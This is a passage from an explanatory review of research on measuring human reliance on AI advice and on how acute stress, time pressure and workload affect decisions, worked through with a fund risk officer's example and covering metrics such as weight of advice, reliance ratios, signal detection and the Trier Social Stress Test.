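| | Difference between the recommendations | Difference it caused in final portfolios | Pass-through |
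|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual return | 3.12 points | 1.22 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.26 points | 2.15 points | 34% |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.071 | 0.012 | None detected |

The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility, so it measures how much extra return an investor gets for the risk taken. The advice changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on this ratio. The two recommendations had similar ratios, so following one rather than the other would have made little difference. Which one has the better ratio depends on the researchers' assumption that the products' returns were unrelated, and a modest correlation of 0.2 between them would reverse the order. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether receiving any advice led to better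 portfolios.

Of the 400 participants, 323 (81%) revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation they had received. Choi and colleagues calculated a version of weight of advice for portfolios, which averaged 0.51 among those who revised and 0.41 when the other 77 participants were counted as zero. These figures differ from the pass-through of 0.37 because weight of advice measures each person's movement relative to their own distance from the advice, while pass-through compares two groups along one fixed line. A placebo test showed little sign that simply taking a second look had inflated the weight of advice, since portfolio changes followed the recommendation people had seen and were unrelated to the one they had not.

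On average, close to half of each portfolio revision, measured by its squared length, went in directions unrelated to the advice. About 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true of only 3%. Those who were wrong about this revised as much as everyone else, but a smaller share of their revision went towards the advice. The researchers asked about the belief afterwards, so it may have been an excuse for ignoring the recommendation rather than the reason.

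This is strong evidence that the content of AI advice changes financial choices, but it comes from a single hypothetical decision made without pressure. To study stress, a tester would randomise the advice in both a calm and a stressed condition and compare the two pass-through figures. A rise from 37% to 55%, for example, would mean that the same difference in advice had more effect under stress, though it would not show whether people were wiser to follow the advice.

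### Work with no first answer

An officer who uses a chatbot to write a risk report may consult it dozens of times, and there is no single first estimate to compare with the result. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose measuring how much of the work the person handed over. Software records the screen, keystrokes and mouse clicks, and language models divide the recording into steps. For each step done with AI, a model then writes out the steps that an average person would have needed without it. If the actual session has $n$ steps and the imagined session without AI has $m$, the offloading score is

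$$\frac{m - n}{m}$$

Suppose a session has 60 steps, 10 of them done with AI, and those 10 would have taken 50 steps by hand. Without AI, the session would have taken 100 steps, so the score is 0.4.

The researchers tested the score on 40 freelance developers who built web applications with AI tools of their choice. Twenty had one hour and twenty had four. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four (p = 0.018). Simpler measures did not differ clearly between the groups. The share of code that came from the AI was 15.2% with one hour and 5.2% with four, which just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.072), and self-reported mental load was almost the same.

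Padmakumar and colleagues count this as a success because they assume, from earlier studies, that time pressure increases reliance. Since they used that assumption to validate the measure, the result can't also serve as independent proof of it.

Extra unassisted work also lowers the score, even if the person delegates exactly as much. In the example, 50 more steps of polishing by hand would make the session 110 steps long and the imagined one 150, and the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.27. Developers with one hour took about as many AI-assisted steps as those with four (17 against 18 on average) but fewer unassisted steps (132 against 157), so the two groups' scores could differ even if they delegated equally. This may not be the whole explanation, because developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly about twice as often (25.6% of labelled interactions against 11.9%). Still,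 a tester should report the numbers of assisted and unassisted steps beside the score.

The imagined session is the weakest part of the method. Human raters found more than 85% of a sample of its steps at least moderately plausible, but the session describes an average user, and a skilled developer might have needed far fewer steps. Steps also vary in how much thought they take. The score can detect a change in how much work people hand to a tool, but not whether the tool changed their conclusions. A high score isn't necessarily bad, since some of the developers who offloaded a lot of work could still explain their code well.

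Researchers can also look for influence in the finished work. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese medical centres. Patients assigned to the chatbot described their symptoms to it before their appointment, and it wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialist read the report, usually in about 15 seconds, before seeing the patient. For the other patients, the specialist saw only their age and sex beforehand.

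The researchers tested whether the reports had changed the specialists' decisions by comparing 576 clinical notes on patients who had used the chatbot with 300 on patients who had not. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on two-thirds of the notes and tested whether it could tell the two kinds apart in the remaining third. It scored 0.57 on F1, a measure that combines the share of chatbot users' notes it found with how often it was right when it labelled a note as a chatbot user's. Tossing a coin for each note would score about the same with this mix of notes. The researchers also found no significant differences between the two groups in the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments.

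This is weaker evidence than Tao and colleagues suggest when they call it "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's content. The specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which was meant to stop them from copying text into their notes, so the study's design removed the most obvious sign of influence. The same specialists also saw both kinds of patient, and any habit they picked up from the reports could have spread to their other notes. Most importantly, advice can change individual decisions without changing the overall pattern. If reports change one patient's diagnosis from asthma to bronchitis and another's from bronchitis to asthma, both patients are affected but the notes as a group look the same.

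Other results from the trial suggest that the reports had some influence. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when patients had used the chatbot alone, and 63 of the 111 specialists named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The diagnoses in the reports and the notes matched in 66.7% of cases and clearly disagreed in only a few per cent. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. But the chatbot and the specialist had both questioned the same patient, so they could have agreed without any influence. Their agreement is therefore no stronger as evidence of influence than the classifier's failure is as evidence against it.

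Randomising the content of the reports would give a clearer answer. Where two diagnoses were defensible, half the reports could list one first and half the other. The researchers could then count how often each diagnosis appeared in the specialists' notes.

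## Measuring whether following the advice was right

A forecast that changes the risk officer's decision may make it better or worse, and a tester can find out which from the cases where the officer and the tool disagree.

### Four outcomes and two ratios

If the officer and the tool give different answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the loss will exceed the limit, one of them must be right. She can follow the tool or keep her own answer, so there are four possible outcomes:

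| | She follows the tool | She keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is right and she was wrong | Correct AI reliance | Under-reliance |
| The tool is wrong and she was right | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turn these outcomes into two ratios:

$$\text{Relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

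$$\text{Relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

The first ratio is the hit rate from the formula for the pair's accuracy, and the second is one minus the false alarm rate. Someone who follows all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who ignores it all scores 0 and 1, so either ratio is easy to misread alone. Neither counts cases where the person and the tool agree from the start.

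Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The software was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. With a typical selection, each participant would have seen about two wrong recommendations, and would have had the right answer beforehand on perhaps one of them. Even with eight wrong recommendations, each participant had the right answer beforehand on only about four, so a single decision could change a person's ratio by 25 percentage points.

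Participants who saw plain advice followed it almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. They corrected 29.6% of their wrong answers and gave up 28.1% of their right ones. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% of right answers kept as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the participants seem to have been generally reluctant to change their answers. A second group, who also saw which words had influenced the software, corrected 38.9% of their wrong answers and gave up about 31% of their right ones, which suggests a slight ability to tell good advice from bad.

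The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only listed features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Whether such a change helps people depends on how often the tool is right, which neither ratio measures.

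### When over-reliance and accuracy rise together

Suppose the officer and a tool both judge 100 past mornings. The tool is right on 80 and the officer alone on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 56 mornings and both wrong on 6. On the other 38 they disagree, with the tool right on 24 and the officer on 14. The tester runs the cases once without a time limit and once with the officer in a hurry:

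| | Calm | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Both right from the start | 56 | 56 |
| Follows the tool when it is right (24 chances) | 12 | 20 |
| Keeps her answer when the tool is wrong (14 chances) | 10 | 4 |
| **Total right** | **78** | **80** |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 83% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71% | 29% |

When hurried, the participant made 10 over-reliant decisions, up from 4, but her accuracy rose by two points because she also accepted eight more of the tool's corrections. A tester could therefore report that hurry did harm or that it helped, depending on whether they measured only over-reliance or only accuracy.

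The hurried habit gives better results only while the tool stays accurate. Suppose the market falls and the tool is right on just 50 mornings out of 100, while the officer's own accuracy and her two ratios stay the same. She and the tool disagree on 50 mornings, and she is right on 35 of them. She scores 67.5 (35 + 7.5 + 25) with the calm habit and 57.5 (35 + 12.5 + 10) with the hurried one.

| Tool's accuracy | Officer alone | Calm habit | Hurried habit |
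|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| 75% | 70 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| 50% | 70 | 67.5 | 57.5 |

The hurried habit gives better results than the calm one only if the tool is right more than 75% of the time. A hurried officer would do better without the tool if it is right less than about 67% of the time, and a calm officer would do better without it below about 57%. If a tester reports both ratios and the officer's own accuracy, the fund can calculate these break-even points itself. The calculation assumes that the officer's habits stay fixed, but she may well notice that the forecasts have got worse and change how she uses them.

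Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. With the 80% tool, the calm officer rejects 12 good forecasts and accepts 4 bad ones, while the hurried officer rejects 4 good ones and accepts 10 bad ones. If accepting a bad forecast costs the fund over a third more than rejecting a good one, the calm officer does better even with the 80% tool.

### Three ways to count over-reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately and kept 22 of the 729 results. They found three views of what that means:

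- **Traditional (10 studies).** Researchers compare the final decision with the advice. If both are wrong, that is over-reliance, whatever the person thought at first.
- **Appropriateness (10 studies).** This is the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only cases of initial disagreement.
- **Dominance (2 studies).** Researchers sort all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision.

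Correcting a mistake after good advice counts as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view, but Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance.

The two views also give different over-reliance rates. With the 80% tool, the calm officer's final answer matches the tool's on 10 of the 20 mornings when the tool is wrong, so her rate is 50% on the traditional view. But on six of those 10 mornings she had made the same mistake herself. The appropriateness view counts only the 14 of the 20 mornings when her first answer was right. She gave up that answer on four of them, or 29%. A third formula, in an appendix to the review, divides those four by all 38 disagreements and gives 11%. Anyone comparing over-reliance rates across experiments has to check the denominator first.

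Sixteen of the 22 studies measured the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Ten measured relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance, eight agreement with the AI, and eight switching. Twenty studies tested novices, often recruited through crowdsourcing sites, and seven used a simulated AI, so the results are weak evidence of how an experienced risk officer will behave.

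Most of these experiments also had a fixed right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. If a chatbot drafts a risk report with nine sound claims and one wrong figure, an officer who signs it has followed both good and bad advice. A tester can score each claim separately, but only if someone can establish whether it is true.

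### Sensitivity and criterion

The hurried officer followed more good advice and more bad advice. She may have become worse at telling them apart, or just readier to accept whatever the tool forecast. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two changes. *Sensitivity* ($d'$) is her ability to tell good advice from bad, and the *criterion* ($c$) is how much persuading she needs before she accepts any advice:

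$$d' = Z(\text{HR}) - Z(\text{FAR}) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(\text{HR}) + Z(\text{FAR})]$$

HR is the share of right opposing advice that she follows, and FAR is the share of wrong opposing advice that she follows. $Z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A sensitivity of 0 means she follows right and wrong advice equally often. A positive criterion means she tends to reject advice, and a negative one means she tends to accept it.

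The table applies the formulas to the officer, the hotel-review experiment and ten datasets that *Beyond AI advice* brings together. Those datasets contain about 41,000 decisions on topics such as skin cancer, faked videos and the likelihood of rearrest.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer, calm | 50% | 29% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
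| Officer, hurried | 83% | 71% | 0.40 | −0.77 |
| Hotel reviews, plain advice | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Hotel reviews, with influential words shown | 39% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ten datasets, on average | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Hurrying lowered the officer's sensitivity somewhat but changed her criterion far more. If her sensitivity had stayed at 0.57 while she followed the same 83% of good advice, she would have kept 4.8 of her 14 right answers instead of 4.

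Stress could plausibly affect either sensitivity or the criterion. An officer with two minutes to decide may have no time to open the price file that would expose a bad forecast, which would lower her sensitivity. Her criterion would fall if she accepted forecasts to finish quickly, or because she expected less blame for a loss the tool failed to predict. The criterion would rise if she stopped trusting the tool after it missed yesterday's crash. More time or clearer evidence may restore sensitivity, while seeing the tool's recent record may be enough to correct a criterion that has drifted.

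A fall in the criterion is sometimes the right change. In the ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with the person, it was right more often than they were, yet people usually stuck to their own answer. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate, so people would have gained by simply accepting more of its advice. In judging whether book reviews were positive, the AI was 84% accurate and people alone were 88% accurate, and people mainly needed to get better at telling good advice from bad. When a falling market makes a tool less accurate, the officer should usually raise her criterion, so a criterion that stays constant is also a problem.

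Researchers can also apply signal detection to the task itself. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was 70% accurate. The AI's recommendations lowered the criterion for saying the theme was present but did not significantly change sensitivity or overall accuracy, so an accuracy score could miss the effect. For the officer, the equivalent would be ordering a sale on weaker evidence, which would mean fewer missed losses but more needless sales.

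Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but that is debatable. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present (their criterion was about 1.16), so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is bad depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Participants who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation kept roughly the same criterion as people working alone. They also took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people given a plain recommendation, so the design that best preserved people's own criterion may be hard to use in a hurry.

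### What each failing costs

Counting over-reliant decisions can lead to contradictory recommendations. If a person using a tool does worse than the tool alone, she apparently should have followed it more. But when researchers list her mistakes, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests she should have followed it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, trace the contradiction to a definition that mixes following the tool at the wrong overall rate with following it in the wrong cases.

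They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the tool. They then compare her score with three others:

1. The *baseline* is the better of the person alone and the tool alone. In the 100-morning example with the good tool, it is 80.
2. The *benchmark* is the score of an ideally rational person who sees the same case, her own answer and the tool's, and picks the answer more likely to be right. If the evidence always reveals which of the two is right, the benchmark is 56 + 24 + 14 = 94.
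3. The *constrained benchmark* is the best score that such a person could get if she had to follow the tool exactly as often as the real officer did.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and the discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the real score. The calm officer follows the tool in 16 disagreements. With perfect judgement, she would have followed it on 16 mornings when it was right and kept her own 14 right answers, scoring 86. The hurried officer follows the tool 30 times. Even with perfect judgement, she would have had to follow it on six mornings when it was wrong, and she would have scored 88.

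| | Calm | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreements in which she follows the tool | 42% | 79% |
| Constrained benchmark | 86 | 88 |
| Actual score | 78 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 8 points | 6 points |
| Discrimination loss | 8 points | 8 points |

The ideal rate is 63% (24 of 38), so the calm officer under-relies and the hurried one over-relies. Hurry lowered her sensitivity but did not raise her discrimination loss, because someone who follows nearly all the advice has fewer choices to get wrong. Guo and colleagues also divide each loss by the 14 points between baseline and benchmark, so that researchers can compare different tasks. The framework can measure results in money instead of correct answers, so that a missed $5 million loss counts for more than a needless sale.

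The benchmark is the hardest part to estimate. If every case in an experiment is different, the data can't show how often the tool is right for each exact kind of case. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating the recorded outcomes as fully predictable, and a lower bound by grouping similar cases. The upper bound overstates what any real person could achieve. In the officer's case, a benchmark of 94 is fair only if the tester wrote the cases so that the screen showed which answer was right. Otherwise the benchmark counts unavoidable mistakes against her, which is the rational-reliance objection.

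Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made participants over-rely on it. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions hurt far more, so a warning to trust the AI less would have helped little. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, even a perfectly rational participant would barely have outperformed the AI working alone. Testers can run the same analysis after a pilot study to avoid paying for an experiment that could not show a benefit.

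The framework needs a first answer for every case, which people at work seldom give. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, offer a simpler method that needs only three percentages: the tool's accuracy ($P$), the share of final decisions that match its advice ($A$) and the share of final decisions that are right ($F$). For yes-or-no decisions, their equations give the share of all cases in which the person followed right advice:

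$$\frac{A + F + P - 100}{2}$$

The tool is right on 80 of the 100 mornings. The calm officer's final answers match the tool's on 78 mornings and are right on 78, so she followed right advice on (78 + 78 + 80 − 100) / 2 = 68 mornings and wrong advice on the other 10. The hurried officer followed right advice on 76 mornings and wrong advice on 16. Unless the officers also answer before seeing the advice, the tester can't tell which of those wrong decisions they would have made anyway.

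Schoeffer and colleagues also show that accuracy can be a misleading measure of judgement. Suppose a tool is right 70% of the time and its user can't tell good advice from bad. If a new screen design leads her to follow 90% of its advice instead of 50%, her accuracy rises from 50% to 66%, although she is no better at spotting errors.

### Beating both the person and the tool

A person and a tool achieve *complementarity* when they do better together than either does alone. Schemmer and colleagues use this as their test of appropriate reliance. The officer fails it with the 80% tool, because she scores 78 when calm and 80 when hurried. If she could accept 20 of the 24 good corrections, as she does when hurried, and still keep 10 of her 14 right answers, as she does when calm, she would score 86.

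*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. People still tend to do better with advice than without it. Those experiments all used older systems, but better tools do not make complementarity, where the pair outperforms both the person and the tool, easier to achieve. Schoeffer and colleagues show that with a tool that is 90% accurate, a person who follows less than 80% of its advice is certain to do worse than the tool. A person who can't tell the tool's errors from its correct answers should not expect to beat it, however often she follows its advice.

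In later experiments, researchers have tried to help people find errors in the advice by showing them more of the information behind it. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants also saw the separate assessment from each source. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them led people to follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When they conflicted, seeing them did not change people's decisions, although the conflict might have prompted a closer look.

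The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants had no way of knowing this. Their response was reasonable, since agreement between separate sources outside the laboratory often suggests that they are right, but it didn't help in this experiment. A risk officer could be misled in the same way if two forecasts agree only because both use Friday's prices.

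In *More Isn't Always Better*, 348 people received advice from one, three or five AIs, each 70% accurate. Three AIs improved accuracy over one, but five brought no further gain. People over-relied on the AIs when most of them agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. As with the hurried officer, a change that raised accuracy could also make people more vulnerable to a shared mistake.

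*Beyond AI advice* proposes using AI without showing people its advice. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This arrangement was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of the gain comes from extra human work. The researchers calculated the results by pairing up decisions that people had made alone, and did not test the arrangement with live teams.

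The tie-break method does better than giving advice when the AI is right, but worse when it is wrong. The second person sided with a correct AI in 71% of disagreements, about twice as often as people accepted correct advice. But the second person overruled a wrong AI only 47% of the time, whereas people receiving advice kept their own right answers 80% of the time. At these rates, the tie-break method would give 79.6 right answers over the 100 mornings with the 80% tool, compared with 75.4 for giving advice. With the 50% tool, it would give 62.1, compared with 68.1. The two methods do equally well when the tool is right about 68% of the time. In a falling market, the fund would also need the second officer on 50 mornings instead of 38, just when everyone is busiest.

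## What counts as a stressed condition

When the market falls, a risk officer may have less time for each decision, more portfolios to check and more money at risk. Her heart may race, and the tool's forecasts may get worse. Researchers use the word "stress" for all of these, although each can change her decisions for a different reason. A tester has to choose which one to produce and then check that the test produced it.

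### Five conditions and their checks

| Condition | How to produce it | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Allow less time than the person would usually take | Response times, and how often people run out of time |
| Heavy workload | Add tasks that people must do at the same time | Workload ratings, and mistakes on the added tasks |
| High stakes | Attach money or other consequences to the result | Ask people what they thought they could gain or lose |
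| Acute bodily stress | Have strangers judge the person, or cause brief pain with cold | Cortisol, heart rate, and anxiety ratings before and after |
| Changed environment | Use cases unlike those in the tool's past data | Score the tool alone on those cases |

A single time limit for everyone puts more pressure on slow workers than on fast ones. *Making decisions immediately post-stress* describes a task that avoids this problem. The computer kept adjusting the time limit on arithmetic problems so that each person always had less time than their own average.

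Workload is how much a person has to do at once, but researchers sometimes confuse it with how much time she has to do it. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers*, a student thesis, described a time limit as "cognitive load". The limit applied only in the second half of the experiment, so practice could have hidden its effect.

Workload can also affect trust and behaviour differently. Pearson (2016) had people choose the safest route for a military convoy while a human and an automated tool gave conflicting advice, and their trust in the tool fell as their workload rose. But when USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, studied military aviators, heavier workload made them comply with automation more. The two results are compatible, since people can rely on a tool they don't much trust.

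Stakes are hard to raise in a laboratory, where participants can usually lose no more than a small bonus. In an experiment on stress and AI advice, McGuire and Bernkopf paid every participant 40 cents for each correct answer but told only half of them about it (*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, 2023). This kept the payments equal and changed only what people believed was at stake.

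Acute bodily stress is a short response to a threat. It differs from chronic stress, which builds up over a career. For that reason, *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI for ambulance crews, deals only with acute stress. Researchers can learn little from a laboratory session about an officer who has slept badly for three months.

Asking people how stressed they feel is the easiest check, but a tester can't use their answers to identify which condition she has produced. Nicole, Giguère and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Stress Induction for Spaceflight Scenarios*, had 120 people do three computer tasks at once, in easy scenarios and in a hard one with time pressure. During the hard scenario, a third of the participants also heard a distracting noise and another third had an evaluator present. Stress ratings, workload ratings and breathing rate rose in all three groups. Only the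 group with the evaluator had a clearly higher heart rate than in the easy scenarios.

People who gave high stress ratings also tended to give high workload ratings (the correlation was 0.795), but heart rate had no significant correlation with either. Testers therefore need a bodily measure to study bodily stress, and they should also use it when studying workload, to check that they aren't causing bodily stress as well.

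The fifth condition is about the tool, and the officer may not know it is present. She can be calm while the forecasts fail because the market has moved outside anything in the tool's data. Questionnaires and saliva samples can't detect this, so the tester has to compare the forecasts with the correct answers.

### How a falling market combines them

Market stress combines these conditions. Losses raise the stakes and may set off a bodily response, fast-moving prices shorten the time for each decision, and several portfolios may need attention at once. The evidence is also more uncertain, which makes the decisions harder for anyone, and prices may differ from those used to build the tool. If officers follow the forecasts more often during a crash, any of these could be the reason.

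In a crash, the falling prices that frighten the officer are also evidence that should change her decision, so if she sells more, she may be panicking or responding sensibly to the news. *Predicting price intervals under exogenously induced stress*, a plan for an experiment on price forecasts, proposes causing stress from outside the task by wrapping a cold pack around participants' arms, which leaves the prices on the screen unchanged. But a painful arm may not affect judgement in the same way as a $5 million loss.

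A test of people in market stress also differs from a bank stress test. In a bank stress test, a regulator or the bank itself assumes a shock, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and calculates the losses to see whether the bank would still have enough capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). Nobody has to make decisions under pressure, so a bank could pass even if its officers accept every faulty forecast they see. A tester can still use the same shock as the scenario for a test of the officers.

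### The Trier Social Stress Test

The most common way to produce acute stress in a laboratory is the Trier Social Stress Test, which relies on the discomfort of being judged by strangers. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025), used a version that takes 15 minutes:

1. The participant gives saliva samples and rests, so that the experimenters have a baseline.
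2. She has five minutes to prepare a speech persuading a panel to hire her for her dream job.
3. The experimenters take away her notes. She then speaks for five minutes in front of two "experts" in lab coats, who film her and do not smile, nod or answer questions.
4. For five more minutes she counts down aloud from 2,047 in steps of 17, starting again whenever she makes a mistake.
5. She begins the decision task and gives more saliva samples along the way.

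The control version keeps the talking and the arithmetic but removes the threat. Participants talk about their hobbies and count up from zero in steps of 15, with nobody watching. If the two groups then make different decisions, the speaking and counting are unlikely to be the reason.

Timing matters because the body responds in two stages. Heart rate rises within seconds and returns to normal within minutes after the stressor ends. Cortisol, a hormone that releases stored energy, rises more slowly and stays high for 40 to 60 minutes. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* (2022) puts the usual peak at about 20 minutes after the stressor ends. If a test runs for two hours after the stressor, most of its measurements will come from people who have calmed down. The paper also recommends afternoon sessions, because natural cortisol levels are high and variable in the morning.

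The procedure is expensive because it handles one participant at a time and needs several staff for the panel (*Stress Effects on Mood, HPA Axis, and Autonomic Response*). Cheaper alternatives include holding a hand in cold water while someone watches, and doing arithmetic on a computer. None of these methods works on everyone. Of the 41 people whose cortisol Doroc and colleagues could analyse, only 27 showed a clear rise.

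### What acute stress does to unaided decisions

Doroc and colleagues gave 42 people, mostly university students, a series of packing problems. Each problem had eight items with different weights and values, and participants had to answer yes or no to whether any set of them would stay within a weight limit and reach a target value. Half the problems were much harder to compute than the rest. Everyone attempted 72 problems after the Trier test and 72 after the control version, on separate days, with up to 40 seconds per problem and a small payment for each correct answer.

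Among the 27 people who responded to the stressor, a larger rise in cortisol was associated with slightly lower accuracy. Average accuracy was 79.5%, and it was 1.7 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1) when the cortisol rise was one standard deviation larger, a typical difference between sessions. The researchers had expected a larger drop in accuracy on hard problems but found no clear difference between hard and easy ones in this group. When they included everyone, the drop was concentrated in the hard problems, but only by one of their three measures of stress.

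Time pressure seemed to matter more. Participants used the full 40 seconds on 36% of the problems. On those, the same increase in cortisol went with a loss of 4.5 points. On the others, it went with a loss of 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Open Forum's *How does stress affect decision making?* (2026) reports that when the right answer was yes, stress and time pressure together cut accuracy from 83% to 57%, barely better than guessing.

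That comparison overstates the effect of stress, because people tend to run out of time on the problems they find hardest, and would do worse on those even when calm. In the original paper, the researchers reported a loss of 18 points relative to the calm session, but a relative gain of 7 points on problems where the right answer was no. Stressed people who ran out of time had become more inclined to answer no, so the change was partly a shift in criterion. If the right answer had always been no, stress might have appeared to improve their judgement. Similarly, if stress makes the risk officer quicker to sell, a tester who gives her only cases in which selling is correct could wrongly conclude that stress improves her judgement.

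The experimenters did not assign the time pressure, and they looked for its effect only after seeing that many people had run out of time. Everyone had the same 40 seconds, so running out of time may have been a sign that a person was already lost. Stress also made people slightly more likely to run out of time. To find out whether time pressure makes stress more harmful, an experimenter would have to give randomly chosen people a shorter limit.

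Other experiments have given mixed results. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* summarises a 2016 meta-analysis in which Starcke and Brand combined 32 laboratory studies with 1,829 participants. Stressed people took more risks, but mainly in tasks where taking risks was a losing strategy. The difference there was 0.26 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen stressed person would take more risk than a randomly chosen calm one about 57% of the time. In other tasks it was 0.01. Stressors involving social judgement had a small effect (0.19), while physical ones such as cold water had an effect that was not significant (0.09).

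Even that modest pattern does not always hold. Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, published their plan before testing 194 people and found no significant change in attitudes to risk. Among the 80 students in the 2022 experiment that cites the meta-analysis, those with the largest rise in cortisol made safer choices in a card game than those who had not been stressed.

Shields, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Exposure to acute stress enhances decision-making competence*, found that stress even improved decision-making. They put 61 students through a group version of the Trier test and gave another 58 a calm version. Everyone then completed decision problems that tested, for example, whether they answered consistently when the wording changed and whether they could judge how much they knew. On a scale where the calm group averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the stressed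 group averaged about 106. The plausible range for the difference ran from less than half a point to 11 points, so the benefit could be tiny. The stressed group's scores also varied more, which suggests that stress helped some people more than others and may have harmed a few.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict with Doroc and colleagues. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), another meta-analysis, found that acute stress impairs working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The packing problem depends heavily on working memory, since participants had to add up combinations of eight weights and values in their heads under a time limit. Shields and colleagues describe no such time limit, and answering consistently probably depends less on mental arithmetic. If this explanation is right, stress should impair the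 risk officer's judgement more when she has to combine six numbers in her head than when her screen shows the total.

### Stressed people with AI advisers

These experiments gave people no advice, so they can't show whether stress changes how much people rely on it. The literature review *Stressed decision makers and use of decision aids* describes critical gaps in knowledge of the subject. Few experiments have since combined acute stress with AI advice.

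*Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction* (Yang, Zhu and Rau, 2026), one of the newest studies, reports a brain-imaging experiment with 36 people. The researchers divided them into three groups, which spent three minutes imagining COVID-19 emergencies of different severity. Participants then made choices about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to buy, saw a recommendation from a virtual adviser called NAO, and could change their answers. Negative feelings and skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose significantly in the high-stress group.

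The high-stress group trusted the adviser less than the low-stress group did (3.69 against 4.66 on a seven-point scale), but the researchers found no significant difference in how often the two groups accepted its advice. This is weak evidence that stress does not affect acceptance, because each group had only 12 people. When choosing supplies for a group of people, highly stressed participants accepted 55% of the recommendations that differed from their first choice, compared with 30% in the low-stress group. An experiment this small would usually miss a real effect of that size, and the result is compatible with anything from a slight fall in acceptance under stress to a rise of about 50 percentage points.

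Interviews suggest a possible explanation. Six of the 12 highly stressed participants said they were more inclined to use the advice when choosing for others, because they thought the adviser knew better than they did what most people need. They may have trusted the adviser less than calm people did, but trusted themselves even less.

The brain measurements are inconclusive. Forehead sensors tracked blood oxygen at 19 points over the front of the brain, an area involved in reasoning. In the high-stress group, the number of points with significant activity fell from nine when people decided alone to four when they had the adviser. In the low-stress group, it rose from three to seven. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the stressed group's lower trust. But the reduced activity could equally mean that stressed people relied more on the adviser to think for them. The choices also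 had no correct answers, so nobody can say whether accepting the advice was a mistake.

### When stress and accuracy change together

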